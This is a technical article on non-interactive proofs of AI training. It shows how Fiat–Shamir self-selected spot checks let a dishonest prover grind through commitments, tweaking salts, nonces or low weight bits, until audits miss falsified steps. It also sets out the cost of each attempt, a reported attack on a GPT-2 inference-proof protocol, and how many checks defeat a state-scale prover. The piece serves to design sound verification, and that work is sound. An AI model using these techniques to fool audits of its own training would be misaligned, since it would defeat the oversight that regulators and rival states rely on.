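# Fiat–Shamir challenges and grinding attacks in non-interactive proofs of AI training

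## What is a self-selected spot check, and why would anyone accept one?

A non-interactive proof of training is a file that a developer publishes to support a claim about how it trained an AI model. Others can check it without exchanging messages with the developer. Repeating the whole training run would take about as much computation as the original, so the checkers repeat only part of it. In a self-selected spot check, the developer's own file determines which part. The developer condenses its records into a short fingerprint and runs that through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any data into a short, random-looking number). The result determines which steps of the run the developer must open for inspection. This technique is called the Fiat–Shamir transform, after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who introduced it in 1986. It is attractive because nobody else has to supply randomness,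 but it allows grinding, in which a dishonest developer keeps altering its records slightly and hashing them again until the inspection falls on steps it is willing to show.

Suppose a state has promised its rivals not to train large models on code for cyberattacks. It reports a training run of 100,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) in response to one batch of data, and claims that every step kept to the agreement. A rival state wants to check this but has only enough hardware to repeat 500 steps. The state making the claim is the prover, and the state checking it is the verifier. A company and its regulator could have the same roles.

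### The record and its fingerprint

The verifier can repeat a step only if the prover kept a record of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this record the training transcript. It holds the settings of the run (including the random seed and the loss function, which measures the model's errors), the training data in the order in which the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Some training methods also carry running averages from one step to the next, and then a checkpoint has to include those. To test a stretch of the run, the verifier loads the checkpoint $W_i$, feeds in the recorded batches, computes $k$ steps, and compares its own result $W'_{i+k}$ with the recorded one:

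$$\lVert W_{i+k}-W'_{i+k}\rVert_2<\delta$$

The small tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions diverge. Shavit takes the procedure from Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. Later papers presented fake transcripts that passed the original version, a weakness that more sampling would not fix. The arithmetic below assumes that repeating a false step exposes it. It also treats every step as a separate unit. In practice, a checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so a prover would save one every $k$ steps and the verifier would sample whole segments, but the formulas stay the same.

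A transcript that the prover can still edit is worth little. If the verifier asks for step 41,207 and that step is false, the prover can go and repair it. The remedy is a commitment, a short value that the prover hands over in advance and that fixes the data without revealing them. The hash of the transcript can serve as one, since nobody knows how to find two different inputs to a good hash function that give the same output. (To keep the contents secret, the prover mixes in a random string before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents and test the guess.)

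Hashing the transcript in one piece has an awkward consequence: to prove that one step belongs to it, the prover would have to hand over all the others as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take a run with just four step records, $L_1$ to $L_4$, write $H$ for the hash function and $\Vert$ for joining two values end to end:

$$h_i=H(L_i),\qquad h_{12}=H(h_1\Vert h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\Vert h_4),\qquad R=H(h_{12}\Vert h_{34})$$

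The prover publishes only the root $R$. To open the third record later, it sends $L_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $L_3$ to get $h_3$, hashes $h_3$ joined with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, then hashes $h_{12}$ joined with $h_{34}$ and checks that the result is $R$. The other three records stay private. To swap $L_3$ for something else after publishing $R$, the prover would need a second input with the same hash somewhere along this path. The path grows slowly with the number of records. For 100,000 records it contains 17 hashes, because $2^{17}$ (131,072) is the first power of two above 100,000. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 544 bytes.

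*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) builds such a tree for each epoch of training (one pass through the data) and records its root on a public ledger. The records for each segment contain the starting weights, optimizer state, batch indices, and ending weights, which are what a verifier needs to repeat the segment.

But a root fixes false records just as firmly as true ones. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) commit to the intermediate values of a language model's answer rather than of its training. They stress that a sealed record can be perfectly consistent in form and still contain values that no honest computation would produce, a possibility that only the checks can rule out.

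### Commit, challenge, open

With a live verifier, the prover must send the root first. The verifier then sends the challenge, which is 500 step numbers drawn at random. The prover opens those 500 records with their Merkle paths, and the verifier repeats the steps. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, the provider also posts Merkle roots of its training states, and the openings prevent it from changing a state after seeing which intervals the auditors drew. Nguyen and colleagues draw the segments from randomness that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

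Shavit's proposal applies the same order to hardware. He wants governments to be able to verify each other's compliance with rules on large training runs, even when the prover has the resources of a state. The firmware of each AI chip would occasionally interrupt the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and keep a hash of the copy. The interruptions have to come at random times, because a prover that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights for every hash they found.

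The transcripts go through the same sequence. The prover reports only hashes of its transcripts. The verifier then picks the parts it wants to examine, and the prover supplies the underlying data to a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, which confirms that the data match the reported hashes and reruns the chosen segments. The verifier never sees the data. Shavit sees another advantage in making the prover commit first, which is that the verifier can keep its methods to itself. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. A prover that must fix its story without knowing the tests runs a risk with every lie. He also suggests that the prover commit to its settings and data batches before training starts, with the chip's firmware logging the hash. At that moment the prover can't know which weights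 a later snapshot will capture, so it has nothing to fit a false story to. (This does not obviously extend to kinds of training that generate their data as they go.)

Shavit says that no provably secure way to verify transcripts exists yet, and he leaves this as an open problem. He does, however, calculate how much sampling inspectors would need to do. For a run of about $10^{25}$ operations hidden among 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, he finds that they would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding a trace within a month of the run's end.

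### What 500 checks catch

Let $N$ be the number of steps, $b$ the number of false ones and $s$ the number of checks. The sample misses every false step if all $s$ draws fall among the $N-b$ valid steps. Lim and Yong give the chance of that, for a uniform draw in which no step comes up twice, as

$$q=\frac{\binom{N-b}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}\approx\left(1-\frac{b}{N}\right)^{s}$$

This is the escape probability. The approximation treats each check as an independent draw, which slightly overstates the probability, because each valid step the verifier draws raises the share of false steps among those left.

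If 1% of the 100,000 steps are false and the verifier checks 500, the approximation gives $0.99^{500}$, or 0.66%, and the exact formula gives 0.65%, so a cheating prover escapes detection about once in 150 times. The length of the run hardly matters. A run of ten million steps with 1% of them false would need the same 500 checks, which is why spot checks look attractive for very large runs. Nguyen and colleagues derive the same expression for segments and report that it roughly matches their measurements, though they tested only networks of at most 500,000 parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

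The number of false steps matters a great deal:

| False steps out of 100,000 | Chance that 500 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65% |
| 100 | 60.6% |
| 10 | 95.1% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

A few false steps can still amount to a large violation. Lim and Yong point out that, in their setting, an invalid unit is a transition that does not recompute, which is different from a unit of skipped or altered work. In training, the amount of altered work can be enormous even when very few transitions are invalid. Suppose the prover takes its model off the record, trains it for a week on forbidden data, and pastes the resulting weights back into the transcript. Every later step recomputes correctly, so the only false step is the jump itself, and a random sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it. A verifier would want to look separately for suspicious jumps. Shavit has something similar in mind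 when he notes that the prover may have to disclose the distances between neighbouring checkpoints so that the verifier can decide where to look.

So the 0.7% figure applies only when the cheating is spread over at least 1% of the transcript and the prover faces a single random draw.

### A hash in place of the verifier

Before the openings arrive, the live verifier in this exchange only sends random numbers. Fiat and Shamir noticed the same thing about their smart card scheme in *How To Prove Yourself*, their CRYPTO 1986 paper. In that scheme, a card proves that it knows certain secret numbers. It sends the squares of some fresh random numbers, and the card reader replies with random bits. The card then multiplies its random numbers by whichever secrets the bits select and returns the products. A fake card can prepare a valid answer to any one set of bits, but it has to guess the set beforehand.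 With 20 bits in total, the guess succeeds about once in a million times.

Fiat and Shamir called the reader's part "passive but crucial". The reader's bits carry no information, and only their unpredictability prevents cheating. So they replaced the reader with a public function $f$. The card computes $f$ of the message it is signing together with all the squares it would have sent, and uses the first bits of the output as the challenge. Anyone who receives the result can reconstruct the squares from the answers, apply $f$, and check that the same bits come out. This turns a two-party identification scheme into a digital signature.

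The replacement works for any protocol in which the verifier sends only random values (a public-coin protocol). It does not work when the verifier relies on a secret, because the hash function is public and the prover can compute it too. A verifier that gives up the live exchange therefore also loses the undisclosed tests that Shavit counted as an advantage, at least for the part of the audit that the hash controls.

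For the training run, the prover would compute

$$e=H(\text{claim}\,\Vert\,R)$$

where the claim spells out what the prover asserts: which rules it followed, how many steps the run had, which model came out. It then stretches $e$ into 500 step numbers, for instance by hashing $e$ with a counter, reducing each result to the range from 1 to 100,000 and skipping repeats. Lim and Yong's software draws its sample in much this way. The prover publishes the claim, the root, the 500 records and their Merkle paths. A third party who comes along later recomputes $e$, derives the list of step numbers, confirms that the prover opened exactly those records, follows the paths to the root, and repeats the steps.

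The hash has to cover everything that the prover could otherwise adjust afterwards. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving the work of reward models (models that score the answers of other models), hashes the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages before it derives any challenge, because a prover can exploit whatever the hash leaves out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proves the answers of commercial language models, selects its own checks with a hash of the complete visible response, so the provider can't choose its words after seeing which computations it will have to prove.

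### The random oracle

The security argument needs an assumption about how random a hash is. The usual one is that the hash behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary public function that answers every new question with a uniformly random value and every repeated question with the value it gave before. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) turned this into a general method of proving a protocol secure on the assumption that all parties can consult such an oracle, then replacing the oracle with a well-chosen real hash function. No theorem covers the replacement, so it rests on judgement.

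Fiat and Shamir had already reasoned this way. They assumed that $f$ is truly random and that factoring large numbers is hard, and argued that a forger has no attack essentially better than guessing. The core of the argument is that a card which could answer two different challenges to the same set of squares could divide one answer by the other and obtain a square root that, by assumption, it has no way to compute. So for each set of squares a forger can be ready for one challenge at most. (They left the proof of the sharpest version of the bound to a fuller paper.)

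The classic result bounds the chance of a forgery by $T\cdot2^{-kt}$, where $kt$ is the number of challenge bits and $T$ measures the forger's effort, in effect the number of guesses it makes. The chance is therefore $2^{-kt}$ per attempt, and the forger chooses how many attempts to make. In the training run, the random oracle likewise gives every new root a fresh and uniform sample of 500 steps, and the prover has no better way to steer the sample than to try another root.

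### Reasons to do without a live exchange

One reason to give up a live verifier, even if it is safer, is that many people may want to check the same training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes that machine-learning researchers publish a certificate with each trained model that any reader can verify, built from a record of every training step plus occasional replays. The paper mentions one conference that received 60,000 submissions this year. No researcher could hold a separate question-and-answer session with every sceptical reader, and an agreement among dozens of states would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

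Another reason to accept a self-selected check is that others can review it later, which was Fiat and Shamir's motivation. A record of a live exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, because a judge who reads it afterwards can't tell whether the two sides made it up together by choosing the questions to suit the answers. In arms control, the judge might be a third state or a later government. Lim and Yong similarly note that if the verifier sends a fresh random value and a third party is to rely on the result later, someone has to preserve authenticated evidence of the exchange. A challenge derived from a hash doesn't require that evidence.

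Rival states may also have no channel that both trust. A verifier that picks the steps itself could choose those that reveal most about the prover's methods, and other parties to the agreement might suspect it of telling the prover its choice in advance. Using a public function to pick the steps avoids both concerns.

Self-selection also saves storage. With a live challenge, the prover has to store every checkpoint until the verifier asks. If the prover can derive the challenge from the commitment immediately, it can keep the selected records and delete the rest. Nguyen and colleagues draw segments after every epoch and report that this cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

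### One draw or many

These are good reasons, and the hash does provide those benefits. But the figure of 0.7% assumes that the prover gets only one draw, and the hash doesn't ensure that. As Lim and Yong point out, the Fiat–Shamir transform makes a challenge reproducible from the record, but not unpredictable to the party that wrote the record. The commitment doesn't limit the prover to one draw either. It stops the prover from changing a root that others have already accepted, but not from choosing among candidate roots in private before submitting one.

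In the example, the prover with 1,000 false steps computes its root and derives the list of 500 steps to check. If the list includes a false step, the prover changes something harmless in the transcript, such as the random string mixed into one of the records, and gets a new root with a new list. One list in 154 will have no false steps, so the prover should expect to need about 154 tries. It then publishes the proof with that list, and every third party who rechecks the proof will find it valid.

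Fiat and Shamir saw this problem in their own scheme. A signature forger knows in advance whether a forgery will pass and can experiment until one does. They therefore raised the number of challenge bits from 20 for the live scheme to at least 72 for signatures, which makes a lucky guess about 4.5 quadrillion times less likely. This requires a few dozen extra multiplications on a smart card, but a verifier of training runs who wants a comparable margin has to repeat more training steps.

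Shavit's arrangement prevents this search because the prover must report its hashes before it learns which segments the verifier will check. A prover that derives the challenge from its own root learns which segments will be checked before it reports anything, and nobody else sees the roots it discards.

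## How can a prover search for favourable checks, and what does each attempt cost?

The prover does all of its grinding on its own machines before it publishes anything, without contacting the verifier, and the attack works even if the hash function is strong. It is therefore limited only by the number of attempts the prover needs and the computation each one takes. For a spot check of 500 steps, both are small.

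### The search, step by step

In the running example, a state reports a training run of 100,000 steps and has falsified 1,000 of them. It may have trained on forbidden code in those steps, say, and entered harmless batches in the record. Its search then goes like this:

1. It writes out the false transcript. This is expensive, because the state still has to train a model, but it happens only once.
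2. It computes the Merkle root of the records and hashes the claim together with the root. The result is the challenge.
3. It expands the challenge into step numbers, one at a time, and compares each with its private list of false steps.
4. If a false step comes up, it stops and throws the root away.
5. It changes something harmless in the transcript or the claim, brings the root up to date, and goes back to computing the challenge.
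6. Once it gets a list of 500 numbers with no false step among them, it publishes the claim, the root and those 500 records.

A failed attempt takes little compute because the prover skips most of the work of a real proof. It assembles no openings, and it can stop drawing numbers as soon as one selects a false step, which happens on average after about 100 of the 500. It also doesn't rerun any training, since the transcript stays the same apart from the harmless change.

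The published file contains no evidence of the discarded attempts. Like an honest prover's file, it contains a root, a list of steps derived from the root, and 500 records that match when recomputed.

### Why a binding commitment doesn't prevent it

The grinding prover doesn't break its commitment, because it opens the published root to the same records it used to build that root. Binding doesn't limit how many roots the prover can try before publishing one.

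A live verifier is protected by a separate property, that the prover can't predict the challenge when it commits. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language-model answers computed by a network of independent machines, states the two properties as separate lemmas. Each machine posts a Merkle root of its intermediate values. Once all the roots are in, a hash of them becomes the seed for the sample. The unpredictability lemma assumes that the seed is computed only after every machine has posted its root.

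But it's hard to see what would enforce that condition on the machine that posts last. It can read the other roots, try candidate roots of its own in private, and compute the seed that each would produce. An extra rule could close this gap, for instance by making all the machines reveal their roots at the same time. A developer that proves its own training run is the only one posting a root, so it is always the last to post, and the seed is a hash of its own root.

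### What the prover can change

The prover needs a supply of harmless changes, and a small one is enough. Thirty bits that it can set freely give about a billion versions of the transcript. In the example, the changes cost roughly this much:

| What the prover changes | Hashes to get the new challenge | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A nonce (an arbitrary number), a timestamp or a comment in the claim | 1 | None |
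| The random string (salt) in one record | 19: the record, 17 levels of the tree and the challenge | None |
| The last bits of some weights in a stored checkpoint | 19, though one of them covers a large record | None, if the verifier's tolerance covers the change |
| The order of the last ten batches | About 35: ten records, 24 hashes in the tree (their paths soon merge) and the challenge | Ten steps |
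| The order of the first batches, or the random seed of the run | The whole tree | Practically the whole run |

In every row, the prover also computes a hash for each step number it draws, about 100 per attempt on average, so "one hash per attempt" means roughly 100 hashes.

The changes that take the least computation are to fields that the training doesn't determine, such as comments, the timestamp and salts. A verifier can ban comments and prescribe the timestamp, but it can't simply ban salts, because they stop outsiders from guessing the contents of the records.

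A prover could still search for favourable checks if salts were banned, because the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise leaves some freedom in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues express this tolerance as a fraction of the distance the weights move during the segment under test. They set it by repeating segments of the verifier's own run, with a minimum of 0.0001. For their image classifier, whose computations on a graphics processor are not exactly repeatable, the tolerance was between 0.05 and 0.84. Changing the last bit of a weight stored in 32 bits alters it by about one part in ten million. A prover could make this change to any subset of thirty weights, which would give it about a billion versions, all almost certainly far inside the tolerance.

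Rehashing a very large model's checkpoint from the beginning for each attempt would take a while, but the prover only has to hash most of it once. A hash function such as SHA-256 processes its input from front to back, so the prover can save the hash state just before some weights near the end of the file, then change only those weights and rehash from that point.

Changing the order of the batches changes every later set of weights, so a prover that swaps two batches early in the run has to retrain from that point on. Reordering batches near the end takes less computation. The last ten batches have 3.6 million possible orders, and trying each one takes up to ten training steps, which is still much more computation than a few hashes.

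Some proposals rule out this kind of variation. In *OVIG*, the public description of the task fixes the batch schedule, and the auditors can reconstruct it before training starts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a scheme for proving how a developer adapted an existing language model, has a mode in which the batches follow from a shared seed, so the verifier can recompute them. (Another mode keeps the selection hidden and proves that the examples belong to a data set fixed in advance.) Fixing the batches makes it harder to choose convenient training data, but it does little by itself to prevent grinding, because it removes the kind of variation that takes the most computation and a prover would start with the kind that takes the least.

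### The number of attempts

Under the random oracle assumption, every new root gives a fresh, uniform sample, so each attempt succeeds with the same escape probability $q$ whatever happened before. Let $E$ be the average number of attempts until one succeeds. The prover always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-q$ it is then back where it started:

$$E=1+(1-q)\,E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=\frac{1}{q}$$

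The chance that $T$ attempts in a row all fail is $(1-q)^T$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(T)=1-(1-q)^T$$

This is at most $qT$, and it is close to $qT$ when $qT$ is small, so each early attempt adds nearly $q$ to the prover's chances.

A few attempts can make a check much weaker. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the forger fabricated 10% of a run and the verifier drew ten segments. By their formula, at most 35% of such runs would pass. Their design gives the forger only one draw, but if the forger's own root determined the segments, five tries would raise that limit to 88%.

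With 1,000 false steps among 100,000 and 500 checks, the approximation $q\approx0.99^{500}$ gives an average of 152 attempts (the exact formula gives 154). The number needed varies widely from one search to another. The prover has a 50% chance of success within 106 attempts, 95% within 455 and 99% within 699.

With 2,000 checks, the average rises to about $5.4\times10^8$ attempts by the approximation and $6.6\times10^8$ by the exact formula. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore multiplies the average number of attempts by about 3.5 million, but a prover can still make that many attempts too quickly for the extra checks to solve the problem.

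### From attempts to hours

The table uses the approximate counts and two times per attempt. Lim and Yong measured the first, 12.5 milliseconds, on a laptop in an experiment described below. The second, one microsecond, is an assumed time for a prover that only hashes. At 120 hashes per attempt, this requires a machine that computes 120 million short hashes a second.

| Time per attempt | Machines | 500 checks (152 attempts) | 2,000 checks (5.4 × 10⁸ attempts) |
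|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 milliseconds | 1 | 1.9 seconds | 78 days |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 1,000 | 12.5 milliseconds | 1.9 hours |
| 1 microsecond | 1 | 0.15 milliseconds | 9 minutes |
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 0.5 seconds |

The prover can divide the work almost perfectly among machines, because each can start from a different salt and needs to contact the others only when it succeeds. For 500 checks, a thousand machines are more than the prover can use, because if each makes a single attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%.

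These figures are averages and exclude the work of producing the false transcript and publishing the final proof, which a prover must do whether or not it grinds. Compared with a training run that lasts weeks, every entry in the table is negligible except the 78 days, which a state could shorten by using more machines.

### One draw or several

The average of $1/q$ attempts applies only if a single hash fixes the whole sample. A design that splits the sample into parts can be far weaker. Suppose the prover commits after every epoch to save storage, and each epoch's root selects that epoch's checks. If the run has 20 epochs of 5,000 steps, the 2,000 checks come to 100 per epoch. If 1% of the steps in an epoch are false, the checks miss all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the prover needs 2.7 attempts per epoch on average. Because it can finish one epoch before starting the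 next, the whole run takes about 55 attempts instead of 540 million.

In general, splitting the checks evenly into $m$ separate draws, with the false steps spread evenly too, reduces the work from $1/q$ to

$$\frac{m}{q^{1/m}}$$

After each training step, Liu and Sharma's software hashes a nonce, the previous record and fingerprints of the model before and after the step. It replays the step if the resulting number falls in the lowest 1% of its range. Liu and Sharma argue that searching is impractical because it would take $1/0.01=100$ full training runs on average to get one that passes.

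That figure doesn't fit the formula above, because 100 is the average number of runs until a particular step is chosen for replay. A cheating prover needs a run in which none of its false steps are chosen. A run with $b$ false steps passes the replay checks with probability $0.99^b$, so the prover needs $1/0.99^b$ runs on average. That is 1.01 runs for one false step, 2.7 for 100, and 100 for about 458.

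The computation each attempt takes is also uncertain. A prover that could go back one step and enter it in a slightly different form would never have to repeat a whole run. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma mix a secret key into every hash and change the key after each use, so that the prover can't draw a second time. The verifier also registers one attempt per nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure. In their fast implementation, the key sits in an obfuscated program on the prover's machine, and they assume that the prover can't forge or extract what the program does. Their protection depends much more on that assumption than on the hundred training runs.

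Schemes that prove the sampled steps cryptographically, instead of having the verifier repeat them, involve further draws. Such proofs usually need several challenges in succession, each a hash of everything before it. *FlashProve-Next* warns against analysing them by multiplying the chance of a false acceptance for one fixed sample by the number of samples the prover can try. A prover can settle on one sample after a single hash, even a sample that includes a false step, and use all its remaining attempts to search for a later challenge that lets the false proof through. Designers therefore have to bound the chance of escape at every challenge separately.

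### The attack on GPT-2

Lim and Yong ran a search of this kind against their own software in September 2026. The protocol covers inference, the computation by which a trained language model produces an answer. It divides this computation into chunks and has the prover commit to the values at every boundary between them. Neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, so the prover can't give one value as a chunk's output and another as the next chunk's input.

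A hash of all these commitments then selects some of the chunks. The prover must supply cryptographic proofs for those and for the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the question and the answer. The verifier recomputes the list and rejects a proof that covers any other set. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them.

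For the attack they used GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It is divided into 27 chunks. The first and last are always checked, so the sample is drawn from the other 25. They took an honest record and replaced the values at one interior boundary with invented ones. This makes two chunks invalid, because the chunk before the boundary doesn't produce those values and the chunk after it doesn't turn them into the recorded output. To make only one chunk invalid, an attacker would have to recompute everything after it. The attacking program then committed to that boundary repeatedly, drawing a new sample each time, until the sample included neither invalid chunk.

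With 2 invalid chunks among 25 and $s$ chunks in the sample, the escape probability is

$$q=\frac{(25-s)(24-s)}{25\cdot24}$$

They ran 200 searches for each of four sample sizes:

| Chunks sampled | Escape probability $q$ | Expected attempts $1/q$ | Mean of 200 searches | Longest search | Escapes with the record fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 | 91.2% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 | 75.5% |
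| 5 | 63.3% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 | 33.9% |

The measured means agree with $1/q$. All four are slightly high, but by about one standard error or less, which is consistent with chance in 200 searches. The last column is a control in which Lim and Yong kept the false record fixed and supplied 2,000 different challenges from outside. The record escaped detection at a rate close to $q$. A prover gets only one such chance with an outside challenge, but it can keep trying until it succeeds if the challenge comes from its own commitment.

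Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds, so the longest of the 800 searches took about a fifth of a second. The prover didn't have to rerun the model. Most of the time presumably went into the commitment, which takes more computation than a hash because the prover must later be able to prove arithmetic facts about the committed values. On the same laptop, committing to an honest GPT-2 record and proving five chunks took 28 seconds, so the search adds almost nothing to the time a cheating prover needs anyway.

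Checking more chunks would hardly have helped. By the same formula, if the verifier checked 23 of the 25 chunks, the prover would need an average of 300 attempts, which would take less than four seconds. The attack fails if the verifier checks 24 chunks, which is nearly all of them, because the sample must then include at least one of the two invalid chunks.

Lim and Yong work for a company that intends to deploy this protocol, so they had little reason to make the attack look easy. They conclude that a real audit needs an outside challenge, although they measured performance using challenges the prover selected itself.

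The relation between $q$ and the number of attempts also holds for training, because it depends only on how the hash draws the sample. The 12.5-millisecond figure does not carry over, because it applies to one boundary of a small model and one type of commitment. With a training transcript, the computation needed for each attempt depends on what the prover can vary. Changing a salt in a Merkle tree would take much less computation than changing a GPT-2 boundary. A rule that left the prover nothing to vary except the training itself would make each attempt take much more.

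### When the sample is too thin to need a search

The same paper includes a run of Llama-2-70B with 163 chunks, of which 161 were candidates for a sample of three. Such a sample misses a single invalid chunk with probability $158/161$, or 98.1%. A prover would therefore need an average of 1.019 attempts to get a sample that misses one invalid chunk, and 1.038 to get one that misses both of two.

These two values are calculations. Lim and Yong completed one honest run at this size, but did not attack it or time a new commitment to one of its boundaries. The missing measurements make little practical difference, because more than 98% of cheating provers with one invalid chunk would pass on their first attempt. Even if an attempt took a thousand times as long as with GPT-2, it would add 12.5 seconds to a proof that took 21 minutes.

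Grinding still matters here if the verifier relies on repeated audits. When challenges come from outside the prover, even a small sample eventually catches a prover that keeps cheating. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of the same corruption would detect it with 50% probability, and 160 audits with 95%. They also calculate that, if every answer is audited, a fine would have to be about 54 times the gain from cheating to deter a prover that cares only about its expected profit. Both results hold only if each audit really has a 1.9% chance of detecting the corruption. A prover that can look at the sample first discards the rare unfavourable one, so it passes all 160 audits and never pays the fine.

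## How many checks withstand a prover with a state's computing power?

A verifier can offset the prover's repeated attempts by checking more steps, and the number of extra checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Suppose 1% of the steps are false and the verifier accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance of being fooled. If the prover can try only one commitment, about 2,760 checks are enough. If it can try $2^{95}$ commitments, which would take more hashes than the Bitcoin network computes in a year, about 9,310 are enough. Small violations are a harder problem than a prover with a lot of computing power, because sampling a plain transcript does not reliably find one false step among 100,000.

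### A bound for every search strategy

The formula $1-(1-q)^T$ describes a prover that tries one salt after another. A real prover could adapt, for instance by preparing several false transcripts and changing its plan after each result, but in the random oracle model this does not improve its chance of success.

Let $Q$ be the attempt budget, meaning the number of different inputs (a claim joined with a root) for which the prover computes a challenge. Each root fixes the records, and therefore which steps are false, before the oracle answers. The answer is uniform whatever the prover learned earlier, so it misses every false step with probability at most $q$, the escape probability for the smallest amount of cheating that the verifier wants to catch. The chance that at least one of $Q$ events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The soundness error is therefore bounded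 by

$$\varepsilon\le Q\cdot q$$

If a prover publishes a root without first computing its challenge, the verifier makes the first draw, which counts as one more attempt. The argument also fails if the prover can find two inputs with the same hash, but with a 256-bit hash the chance of finding such a pair in $2^{95}$ hashes is about $2^{-67}$. *FlashProve-Next* therefore sets separate budgets of $2^{64}$ for hashes that produce a challenge and $2^{80}$ for all hashes together. An honest provider hashes an enormous number of records, and none of those hashes gives anybody a new draw.

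Write $\delta$ for the share of false steps, $b/N$ (not the tolerance in the checkpoint test, which has the same symbol). With $s$ checks, $q$ is at most $(1-\delta)^s$. Requiring $Q(1-\delta)^s\le\varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives the number of checks:

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{\log_2 Q+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{-\log_2(1-\delta)}$$

The numerator is in bits. It grows by one each time the prover's budget doubles or the error the verifier will accept halves. The denominator is the number of bits that one check contributes, which is 1 if half the steps are false but only 0.0145 if 1% are. At 1%, the verifier needs 69 checks per bit, so about 1,400 more checks offset a millionfold increase in the prover's speed.

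For $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, the formula gives:

| Share of false steps | One draw | $Q=2^{64}$ | $Q=2^{95}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 104 | 135 |
| 10% | 264 | 685 | 889 |
| 1% | 2,759 | 7,173 | 9,311 |
| 1 step in 100,000 | 2.8 million | 7.2 million | 9.4 million |

These figures are for sampling in which the same step can be drawn more than once. Without repeats, a run of 100,000 steps needs about 6,920 checks instead of 7,173. The number of checks in the last row exceeds the number of steps in the run, so the verifier would have to check every step in that case.

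The verifier in the running example can repeat only 500 steps. To catch the state's 1,000 false steps at $Q=2^{64}$, it would need about 14 times as much hardware. With 500 checks, it can rule out only that more than 13.4% of the steps are false.

### The price depends on the error target

The table often understates how much the hash multiplies the number of checks, because $2^{-40}$ is already a demanding target for a single draw. Arms inspectors usually accept a lower chance of detection. Shavit's calculation for chip inspections, for example, aimed at 90%. With that target and 1% false steps, a live verifier needs 230 checks, while a verifier that relies on the hash needs about 4,640 at $Q=2^{64}$ and 6,780 at $Q=2^{95}$. The hash therefore multiplies the number of checks by 20 or 30, compared with about 3 in the table.

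Carrying an error target over from a live protocol can cause serious problems. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, describes software that splits a cryptocurrency key among several parties so that none can sign alone. Each party has to prove a fact about the numbers it contributes. The sound version repeats the proof, say 128 times, each time with a one-bit challenge that a cheat guesses half the time. Libraries by Zengo, Axelar, ING Bank and others saved time by using one very large challenge instead.

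Enlarging the set of possible challenges did not reduce the error, contrary to expectation. If the false claim involves a hidden factor of 2, a cheating prover can answer every even challenge, however large the set. An attacker who wants to recover the key from only a few signatures needs a larger factor, such as $2^{32}$, and can then answer about one challenge in four billion. In a live exchange, the first failure would expose the attacker, but when a hash generates the challenge, the attacker can retry in private until it succeeds. A few billion attempts are easily feasible.

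### Which budget suits a state?

Bitcoin mining is a useful yardstick, because miners also vary an input until its hash comes out favourably. The mining difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A difficulty of $d$ means that a block takes $d\cdot2^{32}$ hashes on average, and the network adjusts $d$ so that a block appears about every ten minutes:

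$$\frac{145.09\times10^{12}\cdot2^{32}}{600\text{ s}}\approx1.04\times10^{21}\text{ hashes per second}$$

This agrees with EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026), which put the 30-day average hash rate in late October slightly higher (a zettahash is $10^{21}$ hashes). At the November rate, $2^{64}$ hashes take 0.018 seconds and $2^{95}$ take about 1.2 years. An assumed limit of $2^{64}$ attempts therefore looks far too low for a state if each attempt takes one hash.

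The comparison overstates the prover's power for two reasons. First, mining machines compute only a double SHA-256 over a block header of fixed format, so they can't expand a Merkle root into a list of training steps. haberler.com's *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede* (2026) reported that miners were switching off older machines in November, but a state that bought them could not use them for this search and would have to commission its own chips. Second, each attempt in the running example takes about 120 hashes, so $2^{95}$ hashes amount to about $2^{88}$ attempts.

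A verifier has little reason to rely on either. Underestimating the prover could have serious consequences, while overestimating it by seven bits accounts for only about 480 of 9,311 checks. A state that ran a tenth of Bitcoin's capacity for a month would compute about $2^{88}$ hashes, and a verifier that planned for $2^{95}$ would do only about 5% more checking than necessary. The budget should also cover every run that the state reports under the agreement, since the state can use all its attempts on whichever proof it most wants to fake.

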